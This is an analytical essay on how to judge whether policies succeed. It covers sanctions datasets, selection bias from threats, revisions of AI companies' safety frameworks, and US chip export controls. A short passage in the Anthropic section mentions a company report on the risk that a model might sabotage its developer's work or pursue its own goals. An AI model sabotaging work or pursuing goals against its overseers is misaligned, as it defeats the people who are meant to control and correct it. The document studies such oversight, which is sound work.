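Baldwin also demands that scholars judge policies by the policymakers' real goals as well as the ones they announce. Politicians have reason to announce modest goals, because these make it easier to claim victory later. When President Clinton threatened to attack Iraq in February 1998, he stated an aim so limited that the press expected him to have little trouble declaring it achieved, though people generally understood that he wanted more.

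This advice is sound, but because a government's real goals are private, critics and defenders can each attribute whichever goal suits their case. Evaluators can test an attributed goal by asking what would have led the government to end the policy. For example, if American officials would have kept sanctions on a fully disarmed Iraq, disarmament was not their only goal.

### Scoring three purposes separately

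The Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), a group of more than 50 scholars and practitioners, scores three purposes of sanctions separately to avoid adding unlike effects together. Sanctions can coerce a target into changing its behaviour, constrain it by cutting off money or goods it needs for a banned activity, or signal publicly that it has broken an international norm. The Graduate Institute in Geneva describes the consortium's database as covering all the UN's targeted sanctions (those aimed at particular people, groups or goods) from 1991 to 2014. The database divides 23 country sanctions regimes into 63 episodes.

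Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that these sanctions succeeded in coercing 10% of the time, and in constraining or signalling 27% of the time. Overall, they succeeded in less than a quarter of cases, compared with 31% in a preliminary analysis in *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions*.

The separate rates show how much an evaluator could raise the measured success rate by choosing the purpose after seeing the results. Suppose every episode had all three purposes. Counting only coercion gives a success rate of 10%. Counting an episode as a success if it achieved any of the three purposes gives at least 27%, and as much as 64% if no episode achieved more than one. If the three results were independent, the rate would be 52%.

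The consortium also has a rule for sanctions whose goals change. Its coders start a new episode when the purpose, type or target of the sanctions changes, or when enforcement changes significantly, and they normally require a new Security Council resolution before doing so. They take each episode's objectives from the resolution that opened it. The consortium leaves out comprehensive embargoes like the one on Iraq, but under its rule a second Iraqi episode would have started in April 1991. The sanctions' failure to get Iraq out of Kuwait would then have stayed on the record, whatever happened later.

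The rule works only for declared changes. Coders following it would have missed the American decision to seek Hussein's removal, because no resolution announced it. Coders also infer purposes partly from how the sanctions were designed. That is reasonable when a resolution is vague, but a coder who infers the purpose from what the sanctions do is more likely to conclude that they achieved it.

### Revisions of frontier safety frameworks

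A company can change its frontier safety framework more easily than the Security Council can change a resolution, because no other party has to agree. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Two of the companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, issued new versions during the study, and the researchers compared them with the old ones.

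| Company and versions | Earlier promise | Later promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, February and August 2025 | To have outsiders test its safeguards | That it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, February and August 2025 | To notify law enforcement immediately | That it "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 and 3.0 | To act if a model substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | To act if a model substantially speeds it up compared with "historical rates" |
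| Google DeepMind, 2.0 and 3.0 | To update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable) | That it "may" update them if it considers this necessary |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 and 3.0 | To have named internal councils review decisions | To use an "appropriate governance function" |

Google DeepMind also added a provision that lets it consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how little risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

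Both companies kept the aim of preventing catastrophes but changed the promises that let outsiders tell whether they were pursuing it. Under version 2.0, if a Google DeepMind model doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024, an outsider could have said that it had crossed the threshold. Under version 3.0, whether it has crossed depends on which historical rate the company chooses for comparison.

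The revisions lowered both companies' scores on several criteria. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify its public document while keeping or even strengthening its internal practice. Some of the changes may also correct earlier mistakes. But the companies published no change logs or clear reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether either explanation applies.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

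Anthropic published its reasons when it rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 removed the commitment, which had never been unconditional. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to pass the same danger threshold.

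Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Meanwhile, governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth. A single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for more capable models. The company also argues that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead.

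Anthropic has replaced the pause commitment with promises to keep its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, publish safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and report on overall risk every three to six months. The Roadmap goals are not binding, and the company grades its own progress on them.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is largely giving up hard commitments and changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that competitors will weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. They still think it is better to admit constraints than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

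Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he concedes that readers could easily think the company had bound itself. He is right about the text, but if the company could drop the old promise when keeping it became burdensome, the promise was never likely to reduce risk as much as a binding rule would have.

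### Learning and weakening

A policy revision reflects learning if the company made it because of something it found out about the danger or about what works. The revision weakens the policy if it requires less protection against the same danger. Anthropic's revision did both, since the company had learned that its thresholds were hard to apply and also stopped promising to meet some of the stricter standards.

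What Anthropic learned about thresholds doesn't by itself justify dropping the pause. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous could equally support a stricter rule, and Anthropic reports that it applied the safeguards in such cases as a precaution. The argument for dropping the pause rests mainly on competition. It may be correct, but it depends on a forecast of what other developers would do, which is harder to check than a test result.

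Timing is another clue. The old policy required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals once that model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy raised the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

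This doesn't prove bad faith, since companies learn most about a threshold as they approach it. But that is also when keeping the promise starts to cost them money. Anthropic had just published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, so some of the old requirement remained in another form.

Evaluators should also check whether successive revisions loosen or tighten the rules. A company that only loosens its rules is probably responding to more than evidence, although its early promises may have been too ambitious. Anthropic has also tightened some rules. In April 2026 it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

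### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to record goals and measures of success in advance. *Understanding and improving sanctions today* (Sabatini and Isard, 2025) recommends that governments announce a limited goal at the start, develop a measure of success, and plan what to do if sanctions fail, including adjusting the goal. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024) finds that sanctions on countries are effective only when the goal is well measured. This may be partly because success is easier to detect when researchers can measure it.

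The Security Council put its demands on Iraq in dated resolutions, so later evaluators can establish that the sanctions failed in their first aim. But people could still add aims or choose among them afterwards.

Goals recorded in advance can also be too easy. Within six weeks of publishing its Roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the goals: launching some ambitious research projects, and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both may be useful, but they are work done by the company, at the start of the causal chain. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones. An evaluator should record how difficult each goal is and which step in the chain it measures, or companies that promise little will look best.

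Change logs that give reasons would make the revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind easier to judge, but outsiders would still need to compare the versions themselves. For example, the log that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website describes version 2.2, from May 2025, as a minor revision. That revision excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of the company's security standards had to protect against. Whatever the reason, this narrowed the standard in the same month that Anthropic put it into effect.

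The third remedy is to score a policy against both its original and its revised goal.

| Case | Original goal | Revised goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq sanctions | Withdrawal from Kuwait: failed | Disarmament: succeeded |
| Anthropic's model evaluations in 2024, three days late | Every three months: missed | Every six months: met |
| A future Anthropic model that can do an entry-level researcher's job but falls short of the new threshold, released without the written explanation | Explanation required: broken | No explanation required: kept |

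A disagreement between the two scores helps an evaluator find changes worth examining, but it doesn't establish which goal was better. The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic says it allowed better tests. Doubling the interval was a much larger change than the delay called for, though the company plausibly argues that rushed tests are worse. Scoring only against the original goal would also penalise a company for dropping a test that had become useless.

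When the scores conflict, reviewers independent of the company should judge whether the revised policy protects against the original danger at least as well as the old one. They would need access to internal test results and security records, because the published text can't show whether the company's practices changed too.

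## Threats that worked and cases that are missing

Clear goals and careful coding rules are of limited use if coders never see the most successful cases, which can happen when a target gives in to a threat alone. The result is a selection effect, a distortion caused by systematic differences between the cases researchers observe and those they don't.

### Why imposed sanctions are the hard cases

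The political scientists Alastair Smith, Daniel Drezner, and Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou each developed a version of the same strategic argument. As Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) summarise it in *Talking to the Hand*, a target that would yield to sanctions can usually foresee this. It can avoid the economic damage by yielding at the threat stage, before the sender imposes the penalty. The targets that end up under sanctions are therefore mostly those that would rather suffer than concede.

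Suppose a government threatens sanctions in 100 disputes. The target gives in to the threat in 50 of them. The government imposes sanctions in the other 50, and 10 of those targets then give in.

| What the researcher counts | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imposed sanctions only | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Threats only | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| The whole policy | 60 | 100 | 60% |

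A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions would conclude that the policy usually fails, even though the government got its way in most disputes. The 60% success rate is an upper limit on what the policy caused. If 15 of the 50 targets that gave in early had been about to change course anyway, the policy would have caused at most 45 of the 60 successes.

Ten targets gave in only after sanctions began, although they could have avoided sanctions by conceding when threatened. T. Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers explained such delays in 1999 with a model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. Suppose that 60 of the 100 targets are weak, meaning they would concede once sanctions began, and 40 are tough and never would. The sender can't tell which is which. If every weak target conceded when threatened, the sender would know that only tough ones remained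 and would have no reason to impose sanctions. But then a weak target could avoid sanctions without conceding, by holding out and passing for tough.

In the model's solution, some weak targets gamble in this way and the sender sometimes calls their bluff. The share of weak targets that hold out is

C(1 − p) / (pG)

where p is the share of targets that are weak, C is what failed sanctions cost the sender, and G is what the sender gains, after costs, when sanctions work. If C is 2 and G is 8, the share is (2 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 8), or one in six, which is ten of the 60. The sender then faces 50 targets that have held out, ten of them weak. Its expected gain from sanctions (20% of 8) equals its expected loss (80% of 2), so it has no reason to prefer imposing them to backing down. It has to back down in some disputes, or no weak target would take the gamble. That would leave fewer than 50 imposed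 sanctions, but about 20% of them would still succeed.

The formula also gives testable predictions. Threats should work more often when the sender cares more about the issue, and less often when sanctions would cost the sender more, because more weak targets should then hold out.

### Counting threats as well as sanctions

Testing the argument requires a record of threats. The main one is TIES, which Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) describe in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*. It contains 1,412 cases, of which 845 ended in sanctions and 567 involved only threats. The compilers searched news archives for terms such as "embargo" and "asset freeze", wrote a summary of each candidate case, and had coders work from the summaries.

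A TIES case begins when a government demands a change in another country's behaviour and either threatens sanctions or imposes them without warning. An official's statement or a draft law can count as a threat. Each case has one target, so when the United States and Canada punished India and Pakistan over nuclear weapons, the coders recorded two cases. If the coders find no further mention of a threat for a year, they close the case.

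American law makes a standing threat to sanction any country that tests a nuclear device or sponsors terrorists. TIES coders open a case only when a country breaks such a law, because counting every country that complies as a success would greatly exaggerate how well threats work. The rule is sensible, but it also leaves out any country that wanted a bomb and held back because of the law.

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success and on how researchers treat the 388 cases that were ongoing or whose outcome the coders couldn't determine.

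| Definition of success | Successes | Rate if the 388 count as failures | Rate without the 388 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target conceded, fully or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target conceded or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| Coders judged that the sender got more of what it wanted than the target did | 454 | 32% | 44% |

Of the 576 successes under the second definition, 262 came at the threat stage and 314 after the sender had imposed sanctions. A list of imposed sanctions would therefore omit 45% of the successes. Morgan (2025) writes in *Sanction threats* that sanctions appear much more useful when researchers focus on threats.

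The totals in TIES support a weaker claim. Imposed sanctions succeeded in 314 of 845 cases (37%), and threats and sanctions together succeeded in 576 of 1,412 (41%). Dividing the 262 early successes by the 567 cases without sanctions gives a higher rate, 46%, but leaves out the threats that failed and led to sanctions. Morgan and Kobayashi's stricter figures show a similarly small gap. Of 625 threats with enough data to analyse, 134 won concessions (21%). Senders imposed sanctions after 285 of the 491 threats that failed, and 93 of those sanctions worked (33%). Threats and sanctions together therefore succeeded in 227 of 625 cases (36%). Counting threats raises the success rate by about four percentage points in both sets of figures, compared with 40 in the invented example.

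TIES probably understates the difference, because governments make some threats in private. Coders may find no newspaper record of a private threat that works, whereas the sanctions that follow a failed one enter the data. In an earlier version of TIES, coders found no threat before 178 of 510 imposed sanctions, though some of those senders may have made no threat, even in private.

Morgan and Kobayashi also tested whether governments behave as the bargaining model predicts, and mostly they didn't. Threats worked less often when sanctions would cost the sender a lot, as the formula implies, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included other factors. Threats over security issues should have worked more often than others, because those issues should matter most to the sender, but they worked less often. Senders were also more likely to carry out threats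 that would hurt the target badly, whereas the model predicts the opposite.

Their own explanation is that companies adapt to sanctions by finding new customers or suppliers. The damage is then closer to a one-time loss than a continuing one, and a target that has already suffered it has little reason to concede. The measures in this test are crude, since they treat a whole category of issues as equally important to every sender. But if this explanation is right, threats can work for reasons other than those in the bargaining model. Under either explanation, lists of imposed sanctions omit the threats that succeeded before sanctions were imposed.

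Studies of what makes sanctions succeed have also disagreed, partly because each tends to report one preferred statistical model. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) took 18 factors from the literature and ran a regression with every possible combination, 262,143 in all, on the earlier 888-case version of TIES. They did this for threats, imposed sanctions, and both together. The involvement of an international institution and heavy economic costs to the target were consistently linked to success in all three analyses.

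Other factors changed direction between stages. Financial sanctions, such as asset freezes and cuts in aid, were associated with failure when threatened but with success once imposed. The same was true of disputes over several issues. A selection effect could explain such reversals. For example, if an offer of aid persuades most targets to accept a demand early, the targets that refuse it will be unusually stubborn, and the offer will look useless in a study of imposed sanctions. Bapat and colleagues did not model the link between the stages, so the reversals only suggest a selection effect. Agreement among thousands of regressions also doesn't show that the two robust factors affect whether sanctions succeed. All the regressions use the same cases, so if coders misjudged how much sanctions hurt, the mistake would affect every result.

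### Nooruddin's two equations

Before TIES existed, Nooruddin tried to correct for missing cases statistically in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy* (2002). He took American sanctions since 1945 from Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's data and added the countries that the United States had not sanctioned. This gave him 3,783 country-years (one country in one year), of which 204 had sanctions.

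His first equation estimates the probability that the United States has sanctions on a country in a given year. It uses six measured causes, including the country's trade with the United States, whether it belonged to the Soviet bloc, and whether the two had a military dispute that year. The second equation estimates the probability that sanctions succeed, using causes such as their cost to the target and whether the target was an American ally. Each equation also has a remainder, which stands for everything that matters but that Nooruddin could not measure:

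sanctions are in place if (measured causes of imposition) + u > 0

sanctions succeed if (measured causes of success) + v > 0

Researchers can observe whether sanctions succeed only where sanctions were imposed. If u and v, the unmeasured influences in the two equations, were unrelated, researchers could study imposed sanctions alone without this distortion. Nooruddin therefore estimated both equations together, along with the correlation between u and v. The correlation was −0.849, with a standard error of 0.127, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The unmeasured factors that led the United States to impose sanctions also made those sanctions more likely to fail.

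The target government's determination is an obvious possible explanation. A determined government ignores threats, which brings on the sanctions, and then ignores the sanctions too. The correction also reduced the estimated effect of the target's economic costs by about half, though the effect remained positive.

The correlation depends on several assumptions. Nobody observes v for countries without sanctions, so the method assumes that u and v together follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. It also works much better when some factor affects whether sanctions are imposed but has no direct effect on whether they succeed. Three factors, including membership of the Soviet bloc, appear only in the first equation. Leaving bloc membership out of the second is questionable, because a Soviet ally could expect Moscow to replace lost trade, although a separate measure of outside help in that equation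 may capture some of this.

Another problem is that Nooruddin codes a sanction as successful only in its last year, so one that works after ten years appears in the data as nine failures and one success. Targets that hold out therefore account for more of the 204 country-years than targets that concede quickly, which alone could produce part of the negative correlation.

Finally, the data do not include threats, so the country-years without sanctions mix countries that gave in to a threat, countries the United States chose to ignore, and countries that had done nothing to offend it. The correlation fits the strategic argument, but it would also appear if presidents imposed sanctions to please voters at home, against leaders such as Fidel Castro whom nobody expected to yield.

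Morgan and Kobayashi later linked imposition and success in a similar way, using only threats that had failed. Their correlations were −1.000 in one version and −0.980 in another. Both have the same sign as Nooruddin's, but an estimate at the edge of the possible range often means the data can't determine the value, so the direction of the bias seems more credible than its size.

### Countries that never sought the bomb

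Researchers can study how well sanctions deter nuclear weapons programmes without a record of threats, because they can list the countries that might have started a programme and see which ones did. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) does this for countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons much more likely. Miller argues that governments with a lot to lose from American sanctions then no longer started programmes. Only isolated regimes went ahead, and sanctions had little effect on them.

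The record of imposed sanctions is poor. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses Miller's later book, in which sanctions against programmes already under way succeeded in three of 22 cases. One of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann, compares judging sanctions by this record to judging speed limits by the number of tickets police write while ignoring the drivers who slow down. The number of countries starting programmes did fall, from nearly a dozen between 1960 and 1980 to only a couple in the decades after that, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the author.

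A falling number alone would be weak evidence, since many things changed in those years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and a group of supplier countries began to restrict exports of nuclear technology in the mid-1970s. But if sanctions explain the fall, it should be concentrated among countries that depended on the United States for trade, aid or troops, and it should appear only after the threat became credible. Miller's statistical results fit this pattern, whether or not the analysis accounts for treaty membership.

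This is better evidence than anything in the record of imposed sanctions. American military protection can't easily explain a pattern that appears only after the laws changed, because countries close to the United States already had that protection, and may have needed the bomb less as a result. The supplier controls are harder to rule out as an explanation, because they began at about the same time and may have affected the same countries. Fuhrmann also suspects that the comparison of the years before and after 1976 includes some of the treaty's effect.

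The exceptions fit the theory too. South Korea and Taiwan depended heavily on the United States and had started their programmes before the laws made sanctions likely. Both gave way under American pressure, as one would expect of governments that had misjudged the risk of sanctions.

A credible threat won't be enough to change a target's behaviour if the target expects punishment whatever it does. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, CNAS, 2019) argues that the United States has weakened its own threats in this way. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement.

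### Where the set of possible cases ends

TIES leaves out countries that obey a standing law, while Miller's study depends on them. Baldwin doubts that anyone can say which set is right. Baldwin lists five plausible ones, each of which would give a different success rate:

1. Cases in which a government used or threatened sanctions.
2. Cases in which it seriously considered them.
3. Attempts to influence another country by any means.
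4. Cases in which a government seriously considered such an attempt.
5. All dealings between countries in which a government could have considered one.

TIES is close to the first definition, and Nooruddin's country-years are close to the last. Baldwin thinks even the widest set of cases is selective, because countries that are bad at resisting pressure may avoid dealing with others altogether.

Baldwin also points out that selection can distort the success rate in either direction. If governments impose sanctions mainly where they expect to win, the record overstates how well sanctions would work elsewhere. If researchers leave out routine trade disputes, where sanctions do best, they understate how often sanctions succeed. These biases may cancel out, and bias affects a comparison between sanctions and military force only if it differs between the two.

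Baldwin is right that no set of cases is complete, but researchers can still choose one that fits the decision. A government deciding whether to carry out a threat needs the success rate of sanctions imposed after threats have failed, which is 20% in the invented example. If it is deciding whether to make threats at all, it needs the overall success rate, which is 60%. To judge a standing law, it needs a study like Miller's, limited to countries that might plausibly have broken the law. Without that limit, researchers would credit the law for every country that never wanted a bomb. The biases might cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

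### Companies that move before a law does

The same problem arises when companies change their conduct because they expect a law. Suppose three of ten AI developers test their models for a certain danger before anyone proposes requiring it. Seven do by the day the law takes effect, and eight do a year later. An evaluator who compares those last two dates would credit the law with changing one developer's conduct. Starting the comparison before the proposal raises the number to five, but that includes any developer that began testing for other reasons.

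A bill can also change conduct before failing to pass. Lists of enacted laws, such as those behind the indices in the first section, would leave out such a bill, much as a list of imposed sanctions leaves out threats that worked.

Governments also tend to regulate where they think the danger is greatest, which biases the comparison further because regulated companies can look worse than others even when the rules work. If a rule cuts serious incidents at the riskiest developers from ten a year to six, and the developers it doesn't cover have two a year, someone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that regulation triples the danger. Incident records also include only detected failures, so a rule that improves detection can make safety seem to decline.

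Anticipating a law doesn't always reduce risk, because a developer that expects to be legally bound by its own published promises has a reason to weaken them first. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frontier safety frameworks in August and September 2025, while a California bill that would require large developers to follow their frameworks was pending. Nothing public shows that the bill influenced either company, but an evaluator who assumes that pending laws only improve conduct would not look for such an effect.

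Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, is a clearer case of a company restricting a product while legislation was pending. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. The day before the announcement, US senators had introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Two weeks before that, California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots but vetoed a stricter bill to protect children from them.

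The timing is weak evidence that the federal bill caused the change, because a company is unlikely to plan such a change in a day. The company could have known that the bill was coming, since senators had held a hearing on the subject in September, but it was also under other pressure. Families had been suing it since October 2024 over harm to their children, including the suicide of a 14-year-old, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered it and six other companies to hand over information about how their chatbots affect children. The company itself cited news reports and questions from regulators, which is some evidence that government pressure mattered. But a company in the middle of lawsuits has reason not to say that they made it change.

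Several kinds of evidence could help to separate anticipation of a law from coincidence:

| Evidence | If pending laws moved the company | If lawsuits and publicity did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dated internal plans | Work on the ban begins or speeds up as bills advance | Work follows new lawsuits or news reports |
| Details of the change | They match terms found only in the bills | They answer the families' complaints |
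| Other companies | Those the bills would cover also change, even if nobody has sued them | Mainly the companies facing lawsuits change |
| What happens if the bills fail | The company relaxes the ban | The company keeps it while the lawsuits go on |

Miller tested whether those with the most to lose changed the most once the threat was credible. The comparison with other companies is the nearest equivalent here, but it is weaker because the company with the most to lose from a ban on companions was also a leading target of the lawsuits, so any change it made could have been a response to either. Internal plans would be the best evidence.

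Based on the public record, a coder should record the change in conduct as a real result and the GUARD Act's contribution as "indeterminate". The evidence that government pressure as a whole contributed is stronger, because the bills, the hearing and the commission's inquiry all pushed in the same direction and the company itself mentioned regulators.

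## Chip export controls as a case study

The United States' export controls on AI chips are the AI policy most similar to a sanction, but there is only one such case, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Researchers can still test what caused an outcome in a single case, using a method political scientists call process tracing. They list the plausible explanations, work out what evidence each would have left in prices, dates, documents and behaviour, and then look for that evidence.

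One way to test an explanation is to look for evidence that must exist if it is true. If a shortage of chips held back Chinese AI developers, they must have wanted more chips than they could get. Warehouses full of unused Nvidia chips would refute that explanation. Evidence of a shortage wouldn't prove it, since a developer can be short of chips and lag for another reason. Strong support would come from evidence that is unlikely to exist unless the explanation is true, such as a memo in which an engineer blames a model's delay on missing chips. But outsiders rarely see such memos, so not finding one is only weak evidence against the explanation.

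The strength of a trace as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, as with years without a catastrophe. Suppose a developer that is short of chips has a 60% chance of paying smugglers double the list price, and one with enough chips has a 5% chance. Seeing such a payment multiplies the odds of a shortage by 12. Complaints from Beijing about the controls are almost no evidence of a shortage, because Chinese officials would probably complain whether or not the controls hurt.

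### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has tightened and loosened the chip rules several times.

| Date | Change | Stated aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment sold to China, with most chip applications to be refused | Slow China's military modernisation and surveillance |
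| October 2023 | More chips, more countries, and Chinese-owned companies abroad | The same, while protecting American technology leadership |
| December 2024 | Tighter limits on chipmaking equipment and memory | Slow China's production of advanced chips |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, parts of which the bureau stopped enforcing in May | Keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers that accept security conditions |
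| April 2025 | A halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Keep the chips out of Chinese supercomputers |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Restart China's shipments of rare earths |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 | Support American leadership in AI |
| November 2026 | Licences for Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Stop those companies training advanced models on American chips |

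The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), aimed to restrict China's access to advanced computing for modernising its armed forces, developing nuclear weapons, gathering intelligence and monitoring its citizens. The bureau answered public comments a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American products that companies could no longer sell. The bureau shared the concern and narrowed some provisions. It defended acting without long notice, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

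From 2025 the government also used chip sales to bargain. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just within the earlier limits. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April and reversed the decision three months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming sales was necessary to restore the supply of Chinese rare earths, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The Institute for Progress reports that Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

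Revenue became an explicit aim too. When President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, he said the United States would take 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the licensing conditions, one of which caps shipments of a given chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers. China could therefore receive up to a third of the two countries' combined supply.

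Until the latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. The rule aims to make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models, whether or not the models have a military use, which is a much broader aim than the one announced in 2022.

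### What researchers can measure

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that first shipped in 2022) that would provide the same total computing power.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's share of the AI computing power installed since 2022 | about 10% | not given |
| Computing power available to China, including chips rented abroad | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
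| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Huawei's output of AI chips in 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of Nvidia's | up to 6% of Nvidia's |
| Lag of Chinese models behind American ones, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | 4 to 14 months |

The figure that includes rented chips is from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and the others are from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI.

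China's 10% share in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* comes from customs records and data on domestic production. The United States has 72%. These figures count chips by location, but the people using them may be in another country. ChinaTalk's central estimate for China equals about 14% of its assumed world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 9% to 24%. Counting chips rented abroad could therefore make China's share noticeably larger than the customs records imply.

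Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legitimate supply chains, half of them in a single case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. The paper discounts allegations that may be false or overstated, then scales the total up to account for undetected cases. Its median assumption is that a quarter of all diversion is detected, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The estimated total is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%.

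The other method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers inside China by the volume each handles. It gives a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. Epoch AI averages the two, which produces a narrower range than either method alone. That range may be too narrow, because several cases appear in both sets of evidence and an error in the original reporting would affect both.

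An earlier study, CNAS (2025), estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. This is close to Epoch AI's 169,000, but the two estimates are only partly independent because Epoch AI modelled the grey market largely on the CNAS study. Trade records are a better check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would leave a gap like this, though differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain some of it.

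Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by adding up the memory available to the company. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and China produces little of it. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, about 510,000 depend on foreign memory it had stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum is more optimistic about China and expects it to overcome the memory bottleneck in 2028.

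For its January 2026 estimate of the lag, Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index and measured how long it took a Chinese model to match a given score after an American model reached it. This method can understate the lag if developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. It also leaves out models that American companies have built but not released.

### Explanations for the lag

Smuggling provides good evidence that the controls make chips scarce in China. Epoch AI found that smugglers' customers often pay 50% to 100% above the manufacturer's price, and one broker sold about $50 million of chips for $103 million. Few buyers would pay that if legal chips or Huawei's were good enough. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months during the H20 ban.

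SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, in training a model. This evidence is similar to the engineer's memo in the earlier example because it links a particular delay to a particular substitute. But it concerns only one model, and outsiders can't check how much of the delay the chips caused.

Chip scarcity doesn't prove that the controls caused all of China's lag, because American developers were already ahead in October 2022 and have far more money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The Chinese firms would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Lower AI revenue is a weaker explanation for companies such as Alibaba, which can pay for chips with income from other businesses. Chinese regulators also caused some of the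 scarcity since 2025 by turning away the H20.

Different goals could also matter. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If so, they may have put less into frontier models than American companies. But DeepSeek and its rivals have their own goals, and the demand for smuggled chips suggests that lack of ambition is not the main constraint.

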